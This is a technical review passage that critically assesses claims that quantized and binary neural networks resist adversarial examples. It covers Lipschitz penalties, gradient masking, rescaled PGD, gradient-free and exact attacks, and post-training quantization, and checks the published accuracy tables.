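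Residual networks need one more change because each residual block adds its input to the output of its layers. If both branches have a Lipschitz constant of 1, their sum can have a constant of 2, and 12 such blocks in a row could reach 4,096. Lin and colleagues follow Cisse and colleagues in replacing the sum with a weighted average, αx + (1 − α)h, whose constant is at most 1. Training adjusts the two coefficients and, after each update, moves them to the nearest non-negative pair that adds up to 1. For example, coefficients of 0.8 and 0.6 become 0.6 and 0.4.

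### What the penalty leaves unbounded

A penalty only discourages large singular values. Brau and colleagues explain that the penalty competes with the classification loss, so the weights approach orthogonality without any guarantee of reaching it. For an ordinary matrix whose singular values start between 0 and 1, repeated penalty steps of the right size would converge to exact orthogonality, but running them all after every weight update would take too much computation.

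The problem is bigger for convolutions because the reshaped matrix acts on one 3 × 3 patch at a time, but neighbouring patches overlap, so each input pixel appears in up to nine of them. A layer whose reshaped matrix has a spectral norm of 1 can therefore stretch an image by a factor of up to 3. For example, a single-channel kernel with all nine entries equal to 1/3 satisfies the penalty because its reshaped row has length 1. But on a uniform grey image, each output pixel away from the border is three times the input, because it sums nine equal pixels, each multiplied by 1/3.

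Cisse and colleagues deal with this by rescaling the layer's output. For a one-dimensional convolution of width 2k + 1, they divide it by √(2k + 1). For a 3 × 3 window, the corresponding factor is 3. *Laplacian Networks* (2018) lists this rescaling as one of the three parts of Parseval training. Lin and colleagues describe the reshaping and the penalty but don't mention the rescaling. Without it, each convolutional layer can still have a gain of 3 even when the penalty is zero.

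Batch normalization would undo the rescaling. Each block in their networks consists of a convolution, batch normalization, ReLU6 and a quantizer. Batch normalization divides each channel by its standard deviation s over the training data and multiplies it by a learned factor γ, which gives the channel a gain of γ/s. If all the convolution's weights shrink to a third, s also shrinks to a third, and the block computes the same function. The penalty does not restrict this gain. For example, a channel with s = 0.2 and γ = 1 multiplies differences by 5. *LiST* (2026) includes normalization layers in the product of Lipschitz constants, which is necessary for a valid bound.

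Since batch normalization removes the overall scale of the weights, the penalty probably helps by making the singular values more equal. If a layer stretches its inputs evenly, an attacker has no especially sensitive direction to exploit. Cisse and colleagues found a similar effect in fully connected networks, where Parseval training clustered the singular values around 1, while ordinary training with weight decay left many near zero. In the third layer, 99% of the variance in activations was spread over 81.9% of the dimensions after Parseval training, compared with 0.5% after ordinary training. However, making the singular values more equal doesn't cap the network's gain.

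As the theory section explains, the quantizer has no finite Lipschitz constant either. It is therefore wrong, strictly speaking, to call the finished network non-expansive, and the defence has to be judged by its results.

Later designs build the constraint into the layer. Brau and colleagues describe layers that compute their weights as exp(θ − θᵀ), which is orthogonal for any value of the parameters θ. Other designs constrain a convolution's frequency components, which controls the norm of the convolution itself rather than that of its reshaped kernel. These layers take more computation to train, and sometimes to run, but they guarantee the bound, which the penalty only encourages.

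### Results under FGSM

Lin and colleagues trained the Wide ResNet with three penalty strengths and attacked it with FGSM at a budget of 8. The accuracies, in percent, were as follows.

| Activation bits | Full precision | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 39.3 | 30.2 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| β = 0.0003 | 41.8 | 39.3 | 39.8 | 40.1 | 41.1 | 43.2 |
| β = 0.0006 | 45.7 | 44.6 | 43.9 | 43.8 | 47.9 | 48.3 |
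| β = 0.001 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 49.8 | 51.3 | 50.4 | 51.3 |

With β = 0.001, the gap between quantized and full-precision networks disappears. At every bit width from 1 to 5, accuracy is 49.8% to 51.8% under attack and 95.6% to 95.8% on clean images. This is a large improvement over conventional quantization, which made networks less accurate under the same attack.

Lin and colleagues go further and conclude that quantization itself becomes a defence. The table only modestly supports this. The penalty alone raises the full-precision network's accuracy from 39.3% to 49.1%, and rounding then adds between 0.7 and 2.7 points. At β = 0.0003, four of the five quantized networks do worse than the full-precision one, and at β = 0.0006 three do. The paper calculates the gain from quantization by comparing the full-precision network with the best of the five bit widths, which favours quantization. If rounding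 removed perturbations, fewer bits should also help more, but at β = 0.001 the best result comes at 5 bits and the worst at 4. With 10,000 test images, each figure has a standard error of about half a point from chance alone, and retraining from a different random start would add to that.

Lipschitz control also benefits full-precision networks in other experiments. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) compares two small fully connected networks that both reach about 45% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but have Lipschitz bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8. The network with the lower bound lost accuracy more gradually as the attack budget increased. So the penalty could account for most of Lin and colleagues' gain even without rounding.

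The penalty can also be too strong. The 4-bit network's accuracy under attack peaked at β = 0.002 and declined slowly as β increased further. Tight constraints may leave the network less able to separate the classes. *LiST* makes a similar point about networks that cannot produce large margins between class scores.

Oddly, the 1-bit network classified only 42.0% of clean images correctly without the penalty but at least 95.2% with it, about the same as at full precision. Lin and colleagues attribute the improvement to a narrower range of activations, which clipping damages less. As evidence, they report that capping activations at 1 instead of 6 in 4-bit networks lowered accuracy from 94.41% to 93.49% under conventional quantization but barely changed it under Defensive Quantization (95.14% and 95.09%).

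That may be right at 4 bits, but it seems to imply the opposite at 1 bit. A 1-bit quantizer on ReLU6 has only two levels, 0 and 6, and everything below 3 rounds to 0, so smaller activations should make such a network worse. The result needs independent confirmation, especially because Lin and colleagues used 1-bit activations for the experiments with stronger attacks.

### Results under PGD and transferred attacks

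For those experiments, Lin and colleagues set β to 0.002 and combined Defensive Quantization (DQ) with other defences. One of these was R+FGSM training, which is adversarial training with a one-step attack that first takes a random step of half the budget. They avoided plain FGSM training because it masks gradients. A network trained with plain FGSM scored 94.2% under white-box FGSM but only 51.7% under black-box FGSM.

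The CIFAR-10 accuracies at a budget of 8, in percent, were these. The black-box attacks use examples made on a separately trained VGG-16.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Black-box FGSM | Black-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8 | 39 | 1 | 63 | 64 |
| Ordinary + DQ | 95.9 | 53 | 4 | 59 | 50 |
| R+FGSM | 91.6 | 52 | 43 | 89 | 91 |
| R+FGSM + DQ | 94.0 | 63 | 50 | 91 | 92 |
| PGD | 86.6 | 46 | 44 | 83 | 83 |
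| PGD + DQ | 87.5 | 53 | 50 | 86 | 86 |

Without adversarial training, the Lipschitz penalty gives little protection against attacks that take more than one step. Its advantage shrinks from 14 points under FGSM, a one-step attack, to 3 points under PGD, a multi-step attack that leaves the network with 4% accuracy. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the penalty raised PGD accuracy from 5% to 10%.

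The black-box results for the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network contradict Lin and colleagues' claim that their method "consistently improves the black-box robustness". Black-box PGD accuracy fell from 64% to 50% at a budget of 8, and from 42% to 27% at a budget of 16. Black-box FGSM accuracy fell from 63% to 59% at a budget of 8.

These figures also cast doubt on the FGSM scores. With DQ, PGD examples made on VGG-16 left the network with 50% accuracy, compared with 53% under a white-box FGSM attack. Without DQ, the accuracies were 64% and 39%. Gradients are evidently less useful for a single-step attack on the defended network, but they still work over many steps, because white-box PGD broke it almost completely. Much of the improvement in the earlier table could therefore come from making FGSM less effective rather than from removing adversarial examples.

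Defensive Quantization (DQ) looks better when combined with adversarial training. It raised accuracy under PGD attack from 44% to 50% for the PGD-trained network and from 43% to 50% for the R+FGSM-trained one, and clean accuracy rose in both cases. On SVHN, adding DQ to R+FGSM training raised accuracy from 30% to 47%.

It is unclear how much quantization contributes to this. The ordinary network's scores match those of the full-precision network in the earlier table, so the rows without DQ apparently describe full-precision networks with no penalty. The networks in the DQ rows have both the penalty and 1-bit activations. Separating the two effects would require results for an adversarially trained full-precision network with the penalty, which Lin and colleagues don't report. The penalty seems the more likely source, given how the FGSM gains divided up.

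The attack was also fairly mild. PGD took steps of size 1, with 2 steps for a budget of 2, 10 for 8 and 20 for 16. Mądry and colleagues' network lost about 4 points when the attack went from 7 steps to 20, so a longer attack would probably lower all these scores, but it is hard to guess whether it would also close a 6-point gap. The R+FGSM network with DQ especially needs a harder test, because it matches the PGD-trained one at 50% while scoring 6.5 points higher on clean images. Part of the reason may be that Lin and colleagues drew a random budget for each training example, often well below 8. AutoAttack, which did not exist yet, would still be the natural check.

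Cisse and colleagues found much less benefit from combining their version with adversarial training. They tested only FGSM and measured the attack by the ratio of the image's Euclidean length to the perturbation's, which was about 45 at their strongest setting. At that setting, Parseval training raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy of ordinary networks from 67.2% to 69.1% but lowered that of adversarially trained networks from 84.9% to 84.5%. On CIFAR-100, it lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy from 51.8% to 39.6%. They used a one-step attack for the adversarial training, so gradient masking may have distorted these numbers. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that an orthogonality penalty always makes adversarially trained networks more robust.

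The MIT News article *Improving security as artificial intelligence moves to smartphones* fairly describes the method's benefit under adversarial attack as "small performance gains". The published experiments cover only CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but the article mentions plans to move to larger datasets.

### Re-tests and binary networks

Independent tests of the method are few and hard to compare. *ODG-Q* (2022) re-runs it at 4 bits as a baseline for a training scheme covered in a later section. *Defending with Errors* (2022) reports that its own defence, approximate arithmetic, is almost twice as robust to transferred attacks as Defensive Quantization. But its account of the comparison describes a 4-bit network trained with DoReFa-Net, a standard low-bit training method, and mentions no Lipschitz penalty. The comparison may therefore have tested ordinary quantization rather than Defensive Quantization.

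In *Lipschitz Continuity Retained Binary Neural Network*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to networks whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. They report that spectral normalization, which divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, failed on such networks. They attribute this to the "extreme sparsity" of binary matrices, which is puzzling because a matrix of +1s and −1s has no zeros.

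A binary matrix with 160 rows and 1,440 columns also cannot have a largest singular value near 1, whatever the signs of its entries. The squared singular values of a matrix add up to the sum of its squared entries, which here is 230,400. At most 160 of them are nonzero, so the largest singular value must be at least √1,440, or about 38. A binary network therefore needs extra scaling factors or a different target.

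Shang and colleagues chose a different target. During training, a binary network keeps a full-precision copy of its weights, which receives the updates, and takes the signs of that copy for the forward pass. Their penalty asks each binary layer to have the same spectral norm as its full-precision copy:

L_Lip = Σₖ [(‖B_k‖ / ‖F_k‖ − 1) · c^(k−L)]²

B_k and F_k are matrices that stand in for layer k's binary and full-precision weights, L is the number of layers, and c is a constant greater than 1 that makes later layers count more. The penalty stops binarization from changing a layer's gain. It does not lower a gain that was already high in the full-precision copy, whereas Lin and colleagues try to bring every gain down to 1.

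Shang and colleagues build the stand-in matrices from the activations entering and leaving a layer and estimate the largest eigenvalue with five rounds of repeated multiplication. The estimate equals the squared spectral norm of the weights only if the activations of a batch behave like a complete set of perpendicular directions. A batch of 128 images spans at most 128 directions, and a layer can have more inputs than that. If the activations are perpendicular and of unit length, the estimate covers only the directions that the batch spans, so it can miss the true maximum. An attacker may well look for the directions it misses. Shang and colleagues also assign the sign function a finite Lipschitz constant, arguing that training replaces its derivative with that of a smoother function. The constant applies only to the smoother function, because the sign function jumps and therefore has no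 finite Lipschitz constant.

On ImageNet, the penalty raised the accuracy of a binary ResNet-18 trained with an existing method, IR-Net, from 58.1% to 59.6%, but training took about 20% longer. To measure robustness, Shang and colleagues used ImageNet-C, a set of images degraded by noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions. The mean corruption error fell from 89.2% to 84.9% for IR-Net and from 87.5% to 84.8% for another binary method, RBNN. However, these corruptions are not chosen to exploit a particular network, so a better score is weak evidence that a binary network would resist an attack. Lin and colleagues' full-precision network kept 91% accuracy under random noise but only 1% under a PGD attack with the same perturbation budget.

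## Stronger attacks: when low-bit networks only appear robust

Accuracy under an attack is only an upper limit on a network's robust accuracy, because a better attack may succeed on images where the first one failed. Researchers therefore audit a defence by looking for better attacks. They change the loss that the attack maximizes, approximate the gradients differently, do without gradients, or use adversarial examples generated on another network. The lowest accuracy they find replaces the published one. Low-bit networks need audits more than most, because rounding disturbs the gradients that standard attacks follow.

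### Two early claims

In *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017) proposed robustness as a third benefit of binary networks, after memory and speed. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST handwritten digits, with hidden-layer weights and activations of +1 or −1. Under an FGSM attack that changed each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the largest full-precision network had 17% accuracy, while the binary network of the same size kept 78% without any adversarial training.

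Transferred attacks reversed the ranking of the full-precision and binary networks. Galloway and colleagues trained a small substitute to imitate each network and ran FGSM on the substitute. On the resulting images, the full-precision network kept 73% accuracy and the binary one kept 39%. An attacker without the binary network's weights lowered its accuracy far more than one who had them, so its 78% accuracy under the direct attack is weak evidence of robustness.

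Galloway and colleagues found one cause of this problem. A layer that adds many +1s and −1s produces large sums, and in one of their binary networks the logits (the class scores that softmax converts into probabilities) were about four times their usual size. When they added a small learned scaling factor to the hidden layers, accuracy under white-box attack fell from 78% to 16%.

They also tried rounding one layer's weights at random on every pass, so that the network changes slightly at each step of an iterative attack. They tested this with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation in Euclidean distance that changes the prediction. After 100 iterations, the smallest randomized network still had 71% accuracy, while nearly every full-precision network had 0%. After 1,000 iterations, the randomized network's accuracy was 38%. Lin and colleagues object that random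 rounding is itself a form of gradient masking, and an attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.

The most credible result in favour of binary networks came from PGD training on MNIST. Under FGSM with a budget of 0.3, the largest scaled binary network scored 85.6% and its full-precision counterpart 85%. At the smallest size, the binary network scored 67% and the full-precision network 80%, which fits the idea that rounding uses up capacity. But MNIST is an easy data set, and FGSM, a one-step attack, is a weak test of either network.

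Rakin, Yi and colleagues (2018) claimed in *Defend Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples* that quantizing activations made adversarially trained networks much more robust on CIFAR-10. They passed each activation through tanh, which squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1, and rounded the result to a few levels. In a second version, training also adjusted the thresholds between levels. After adversarial training, a full-precision ResNet-18 scored 48.7% under 7-step PGD with a budget of 8. The quantized version scored 70.5% with 2-bit tanh activations and 79.8% with adjustable thresholds.

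Rakin and colleagues' own results give several reasons to doubt this robustness. Single-step FGSM lowered the accuracy of the 2-bit network with adjustable thresholds to 76.4%, which is further than seven-step PGD lowered it. Adversarial examples from a full-precision VGG-16 lowered it to 60.5%. Rakin and colleagues attribute this to VGG-16's greater capacity, but a white-box attacker can use the same examples, so the network's white-box robustness cannot exceed 60.5%. For the 1-bit version, accuracy was 77.6% under FGSM and 49.2% on the VGG-16 examples. The second figure is almost the same as the full-precision network's accuracy under PGD.

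Rakin and colleagues also reported that two other attacks never succeeded on the quantized networks. The first, ZOO, estimates gradients by changing pixels slightly and measuring how the output changes. They attribute its failure to the quantization inside the network, an explanation that describes gradient masking rather than robustness. The second, the Carlini-Wagner attack, also failed every time on the adversarially trained full-precision network, although PGD fooled that network on nearly half of the images it normally got right. This suggests that the Carlini-Wagner attack was badly tuned or stopped too early.

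### The tanh re-test

In the appendix to *Defensive Quantization*, Lin and colleagues repeated the tanh experiment with 2-bit activations and added a ReLU6 version. All three ResNet-18 networks were trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD adversarial training. The black-box examples came from a separately trained VGG-16 that was also adversarially trained. The accuracies, in percent, were as follows.

| Activations | Clean | White-box PGD | Black-box PGD |
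|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 83.5 | 50.5 | 65.6 |
| 2-bit tanh | 81.6 | 71.0 | 61.6 |
| 2-bit ReLU6 | 79.0 | 48.9 | 59.4 |

The tanh network gained 20 points under the white-box attack and lost 4 under the black-box attack. Its black-box accuracy is lower than its white-box accuracy, which is a sign of gradient masking. Its true robust accuracy is at most 61.6%. It could be much lower, because Lin and colleagues did not run a stronger white-box attack on the network.

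They attribute the reversal to tanh rather than rounding, because the ReLU6 network doesn't show it. The STE replaces the zero slope of rounding with 1 but leaves the slope of tanh unchanged. That slope is 1 at an input of 0, 0.07 at 2 and 0.01 at 3. If training pushes activations towards the flat ends of tanh, the gradient shrinks at every layer, and most of the gradient that reaches the image comes from the few unsaturated units.

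Lin and colleagues' results are good evidence that 2-bit rounding did not improve robustness, but only weak evidence for their conclusion that simple quantization makes it worse. The ReLU6 network's white-box score is only 1.6 points below the full-precision score, and they report a single figure for each network.

### Rescaling the attack on binary networks

Gupta and Ajanthan asked why ordinary PGD struggles with binary networks that have had no adversarial training. They tested networks with binary weights and fully binary networks, which also have binary activations. The attack took 20 steps of size 2 within a budget of 8. On CIFAR-10, a full-precision VGG-16 kept 0.04% accuracy under this attack, while the fully binary VGG-16 kept 78.0%. Restarting the attack from 20 random points lowered the fully binary network's accuracy to 59.3%. In their ResNet-18 experiments, tuning the step size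 never reduced the binary networks' accuracy to zero.

Their diagnosis starts from the gradient that the attack follows. By the chain rule it is a product of two factors:

∂L/∂x = (p − y) · J

Here p is the vector of class probabilities, y is the label vector, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every logit with respect to every pixel. The product can vanish because either factor vanishes.

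The first factor, p − y, vanishes when the softmax saturates. Suppose the correct class's logit is 20 higher than each of nine others. The other classes then have a combined probability of about 0.00000002, so in 32-bit arithmetic the correct class's probability rounds to exactly 1 and its entry in p − y becomes 0.

The singular values of the second factor measure how strongly an error at the output carries back to the pixels. Gupta and Ajanthan want them close to 1. If they are near zero, the signal vanishes before it reaches the pixels. In their ResNet-18 with binary weights, the average was 35, compared with 8 at full precision. A network that sensitive tends to produce widely separated logits, which saturate the softmax.

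The remedy is to multiply all the logits by one positive number β before the softmax. The order of the logits stays the same, so every prediction stays the same and so does the set of adversarial examples. The gradient becomes

∂L/∂x = (p(β) − y) · β · J

With β = 0.1, the lead of 20 shrinks to 2, the correct class's probability drops to 0.45, and the error signal is large again. The gradient vanishes both as β approaches 0, because it is multiplied by β, and as β grows, because the softmax saturates.

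Gupta and Ajanthan choose β in two ways. The first sets β so that the average singular value of β · J is 1, then lowers β further if the softmax is still saturated. The second picks, for each image, the β at which the gradient is most sensitive to small changes in the image. Both add little computation. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent under ordinary PGD and under the more effective of the two rescaled versions.

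| Network | Training | PGD | Rescaled PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, binary weights | Ordinary | 26.98 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | Ordinary | 8.57 | 0.03 |
| VGG-16, binary weights | Ordinary | 47.32 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | Ordinary | 78.01 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-18, full precision | Adversarial | 48.73 | 47.17 |
| ResNet-18, binary weights (BinaryConnect) | Adversarial | 41.29 | 39.34 |
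| ResNet-18, binary weights (GD-tanh) | Adversarial | 42.77 | 42.14 |
| ResNet-18, binary weights (MD-tanh-S) | Adversarial | 41.34 | 40.67 |

So the ordinarily trained networks only appeared robust. The same was true of all the other architectures tested, with accuracy on CIFAR-10 never above 0.5% after rescaling.

Gupta and Ajanthan's explanation fits the binary-weight networks better than the fully binary ones. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a tiny entry works as well as a large one unless it is exactly zero. An image has 3,072 values, so the vector of signs has a length of about 55 if none of them is zero. For the ResNet-18 with binary weights, the average length was 44 before rescaling and about 55 afterwards, so many entries had been zero. For the fully binary ResNet-18, the length was about 55 and the average singular value 1.1 even before rescaling. Its gradient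 may instead have pointed the wrong way. If the correct class's error rounds to zero and the others' do not, the gradient directs the attack to raise the rival scores but not to lower the correct one. Gupta and Ajanthan do not test this. They also give no gradient measurements for the VGG-16 that scored 78%.

Rescaling lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained networks by only 0.6 to 2 points, because these networks are less confident and their softmax is not saturated. Using a fixed β of 0.1 weakened the attack, leaving the full-precision network with 61% accuracy instead of 49%. The robustness that remains in the binary-weight networks looks real, but it is 5 to 8 points below full precision. The experiment does not include adversarially trained networks with binary activations, where rounding interferes most with gradients.

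The masking also depends on details unrelated to bit width. Binary networks for ImageNet usually keep the first and last layers in full precision and add scaling factors between layers. Gupta and Ajanthan found that ordinary FGSM and PGD broke such networks completely, which is consistent with what Galloway and colleagues saw when they added their scaling factor.

### Gradient-free attacks can fail too

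An auditor who distrusts a network's gradients can use an attack that needs only its outputs. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre, 2019) compared two such attacks, ZOO and SPSA, with three gradient-based ones on ordinarily trained networks. ZOO estimates the gradient one pixel at a time, while SPSA changes all the pixels at once in random directions and estimates the gradient from the resulting outputs. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy, in percent, for networks with both weights and activations quantized. FGSM, its iterated version and SPSA could change each pixel by at most about 8.

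| Attack | Full precision | 4-bit | 2-bit | 1-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 88 | 87 | 79 |
| FGSM | 12 | 18 | 19 | 66 |
| Iterated FGSM | 7 | 6 | 6 | 66 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 3 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| SPSA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| ZOO | 0 | 73 | 83 | 56 |

The 2-bit network would look almost immune if tested only with ZOO, but it has no robustness under SPSA. Bernhard and colleagues explain that a tiny change to one pixel usually leaves every quantized activation unchanged, so ZOO measures a slope of zero. Occasionally an activation crosses a boundary, the output jumps, and the measured slope is enormous. SPSA copes better with these flat regions and jumps. The zero success rate that Rakin and colleagues reported for ZOO is therefore what one would expect from a quantized network, whether or not it is robust.

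Bernhard and colleagues also found that ZOO's successful examples on the 2-bit network were very close to the originals, at an average distance of 0.13 compared with 0.60 for Carlini-Wagner. They infer that ZOO estimates the gradient better when it works. Another possible explanation is that most of these examples needed no change, because the network already misclassified 13% of clean images and ZOO fooled it on only 17%.

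Rounding the weights alone had no such effect. At every bit width from 1 to 4, ZOO and SPSA reduced these networks to 0% accuracy, and iterated FGSM reduced them to between 6% and 8%. Gupta and Ajanthan's binary-weight networks, by contrast, kept up to 47% accuracy under PGD. The results probably differ because Bernhard and colleagues left the first and last layers in full precision, so training could keep the logits at a sensible scale, whereas Gupta and Ajanthan made every layer binary.

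FGSM, iterated FGSM and SPSA examples made at one bit width often failed when transferred to another. Bernhard and colleagues attribute this partly to rounding, which can map the clean and adversarial values to the same level in one network but not in the other, and partly to gradients that point in different directions. A failed transfer therefore doesn't rule out gradient masking in a low-bit network, although a successful one can reveal it.

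They suggest combining networks of several bit widths into an ensemble to exploit the poor transfer. Gupta and Ajanthan recount that Sen and colleagues proposed a similar defence, an ensemble of mixed-precision networks, and that Tramèr and colleagues later broke it with a small change to the attack's loss function.

### Solving the attack exactly

A binary network can also be attacked without approximate gradients. In *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018) describe the network as a mixed integer linear program. Each hidden unit becomes a binary variable, linear inequalities tie it to the units below, and the perturbation budget is another constraint. A solver then searches for the perturbation that most favours a chosen wrong class over the predicted one. If the solver finishes, it has found the best such perturbation, and if even that one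 does not change the prediction, no perturbation within the budget can produce that wrong class.

The running time grows very quickly. On MNIST with a budget of 0.01, a network with two hidden layers of 100 units took an average of 27 seconds per image, and one with two layers of 200 took 777 seconds. At larger budgets, most runs reached the half-hour limit.

Khalil and colleagues therefore split the problem by layer. Their faster method, IProp, picks a few units in the last hidden layer to flip, finds a pattern in the layer below that would flip them, and repeats this step back to the image. It gives up the guarantee but handles larger networks. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), IProp changed more predictions than iterated FGSM for nearly every network and perturbation budget tested.

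Softmax saturation cannot explain this gap, because Khalil and colleagues' version of FGSM directly maximized the difference between two logits. The remaining possible cause is the smooth function that replaces the sign function when the attack computes gradients. When they varied one input of a small binary network, its outputs behaved quite differently from those of the smoothed copy. STE gradients can therefore point an attack in the wrong direction even when the loss is well scaled.

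It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Gupta and Ajanthan compared their rescaled PGD with IProp on a binary MNIST network with five hidden layers of 100 units, and PGD changed more predictions at every budget. IProp is not an exact method either, so the comparison does not show how close PGD came to the optimum. No exact results exist for networks as large as those people use on CIFAR-10.

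### Tests on microcontrollers

An outsider usually can't get gradients from a network running on a microcontroller, only class labels or confidence scores. According to *Breaking TinyML*, Costa and colleagues used both label-based and score-based attacks in the tests where 8-bit networks sometimes held up better than full-precision ones.

*Breaking TinyML* objects that such tests only reuse attacks designed for ordinary networks. It instead trains a full-precision copy of the device's network on the labels that network outputs, attacks the copy using exact gradients, and uses the resulting adversarial examples against the original. The copies agreed with the originals on 82% to 84% of predictions. With a budget of 8, this attack lowered the accuracy of an 8-bit CIFAR-10 network from 85.3% to 38.0%. The best attack based on confidence scores lowered it by only 19.7 points, to about 66%.

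The objection is sound, and the ZOO results of Bernhard and colleagues support it. Score-based attacks often rely on measuring how small input changes affect the score, and rounding on an 8-bit device can hide those effects. A pixel change of less than half a level may be rounded away before it reaches the network, and a coarsely rounded score may stay the same even when the activations change.

The claim that the new attack is specific to the hardware is harder to accept. The attack uses FGSM and PGD on a substitute network, as Galloway and colleagues did when they tested binary networks in 2017. It did worse than existing attacks on full-precision networks, so its advantage on low-bit networks probably comes from avoiding the rounding that hampers those attacks, not from a weakness specific to the hardware.

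The remaining 38% doesn't measure robustness either, because an imperfect copy limits the attacker. Someone who extracted the weights could run a white-box attack with the STE. These experiments show that score-based attacks overstate the robustness of 8-bit networks, but they don't show whether rounding to 8 bits makes a network easier or harder to fool.

### Checks for a low-bit result

The general checks for gradient masking apply to quantized networks too, and these audits show where they need tightening.

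- **Does the white-box score survive a change of loss?** After the usual attack through the STE, a second run should rescale the logits or maximize a difference between them. One alternative is not always enough. Auto-PGD, an attack that sets its own step size, used a loss based on logit differences and left Gupta and Ajanthan's fully binary VGG-16 with 0.4% accuracy, but their fully binary ResNet-18 still had 6.3%.
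- **Do transferred attacks do less damage than white-box ones?** The examples should come from more than one architecture, not just from the target's full-precision version. Examples from AlexNet, an older and simpler network, left Rakin and colleagues' 2-bit network with 82% accuracy, while those from VGG-16 left it with 60%. The suspicious white-box scores of ODG-Q call for the same comparison.
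- **Does a gradient-free attack agree?** It should change many pixels at once, as SPSA does. Even then it is better at exposing a false claim than at measuring robustness: Square Attack, a random search, left the fully binary ResNet-18 with 21.5% accuracy when rescaled PGD left it with 0.03%.
- **Does accuracy keep falling with more steps, more restarts and a larger budget?** The budget test is the weakest of these. Gupta and Ajanthan's binary networks passed it despite their masked gradients, which they attribute to the random step at the start of PGD.
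- **Is the full-precision baseline fair?** It needs the same architecture, the same adversarial training and the same attacks, and its clean accuracy belongs beside its robust accuracy. Differences of a point or two also need several training runs.

The final robust accuracy should count an image only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack in the set, as AutoAttack does. Reporting accuracy separately for each attack overstates robustness whenever different attacks succeed on different images.

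## Quantizing a network after adversarial training

A developer who already has an adversarially trained network can round it with PTQ without further training. At 8 bits, published losses from doing this are close to zero. At 3 bits, the result depends heavily on how the quantizer places its levels and divides the bits among the layers, and a crude choice can ruin the network.

### Rounding the weights to 3 bits

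Song and colleagues rounded the weights of trained networks but left the activations in full precision. They tested a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST and a 32-layer wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, each in three versions: ordinary training, PGD adversarial training, and "feedback learning", which retrains an ordinary network to widen its margins. The adversarially trained versions lost clean accuracy fastest as the number of bits fell. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after rounding to evenly spaced 3-bit weights. The PGD attack in the table is white-box.

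| Data set | Training | Clean, full precision | Clean, 3-bit | PGD, full precision | PGD, 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.2 | 99.0 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.4 | 42.7 | 97.8 | 33.8 |
| MNIST | Feedback learning | 99.2 | 99.0 | 39.9 | 35.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 95.0 | 47.9 | 2.2 | 11.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 87.3 | 19.8 | 66.8 | 17.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Feedback learning | 93.8 | 90.1 | 4.0 | 5.9 |

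After rounding, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network lost most of its robust accuracy, mainly because it could no longer classify clean images. Its accuracy under PGD was about 90% of its clean accuracy after rounding, compared with 77% before. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether rounding amplifies an attack.

The quantizer also severely degraded the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which lost 47 points. Li and colleagues used a quantizer that places more levels where values cluster, and their adversarially trained network kept its robust accuracy at W4A4.

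### The norm of the weight error

Song and colleagues explain the damage using the spectral norm of each layer's weight error, ‖ΔW‖. This norm depends only on the weights, so they could compute it without running any attacks. On MNIST, the adversarially trained network had the largest norms and the ordinary network the smallest.

On CIFAR-10, they measured the norms of the four layers in the last two residual blocks and of the final fully connected layer. In the four residual layers, every network's norm was below 1, and the feedback-trained network had the highest. In the final layer, the adversarially trained network's norm was above 2, higher than either of the others. They conclude that the last few layers amplify rounding error more than the earlier ones do.

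These CIFAR-10 measurements can't support that conclusion, because they include no early layers. The norm also doesn't explain why the ordinary network lost 47 points and the feedback-trained one only 4, since the ordinary network had lower norms in the four residual layers. A more direct test would restore the final layer to full precision and measure how much accuracy returns.

### Wider margins, and a mapping that masks gradients

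Feedback learning estimates where a trained network's decision boundaries lie, then retrains the network on generated examples that push those boundaries away from the data. The wider margin should help against both attacks, which move an image across a boundary, and rounding, which moves the boundary itself. Feedback learning helped a great deal with rounding but gave almost no protection against attacks on CIFAR-10, where the 3-bit network kept 5.9% accuracy under PGD.

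Song and colleagues therefore added a second step after training. They passed the weights of the last layer on MNIST, and of the last three layers on CIFAR-10, through a function borrowed from telephone signal processing:

F(w) = sign(w) · ln(1 + μ|w|) / ln(1 + μ)

With μ set to 255, a weight of 0.01 becomes 0.23 and a weight of 0.1 becomes 0.59. The accuracy of the 3-bit feedback-trained network under PGD on CIFAR-10 then rose from 5.9% to 86.9%.

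They themselves describe the mapping as a gradient masking method, so this jump is not evidence of robustness. The Carlini-Wagner attack still reduced the network's accuracy to 23.1%, compared with 21.3% without the mapping. Black-box attacks did slightly more damage with the mapping than without it. Even an ordinary full-precision network, which has no real defence, scored 95.3% under iterated FGSM once its weights were mapped.

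The main result reported for CIFAR-10 is an average gain of 27.84 points over feedback learning alone across 13 tests. Nearly all of that gain comes from the five white-box tests that use FGSM, PGD or closely related attacks. The average gain on the other eight tests is 0.1 points.

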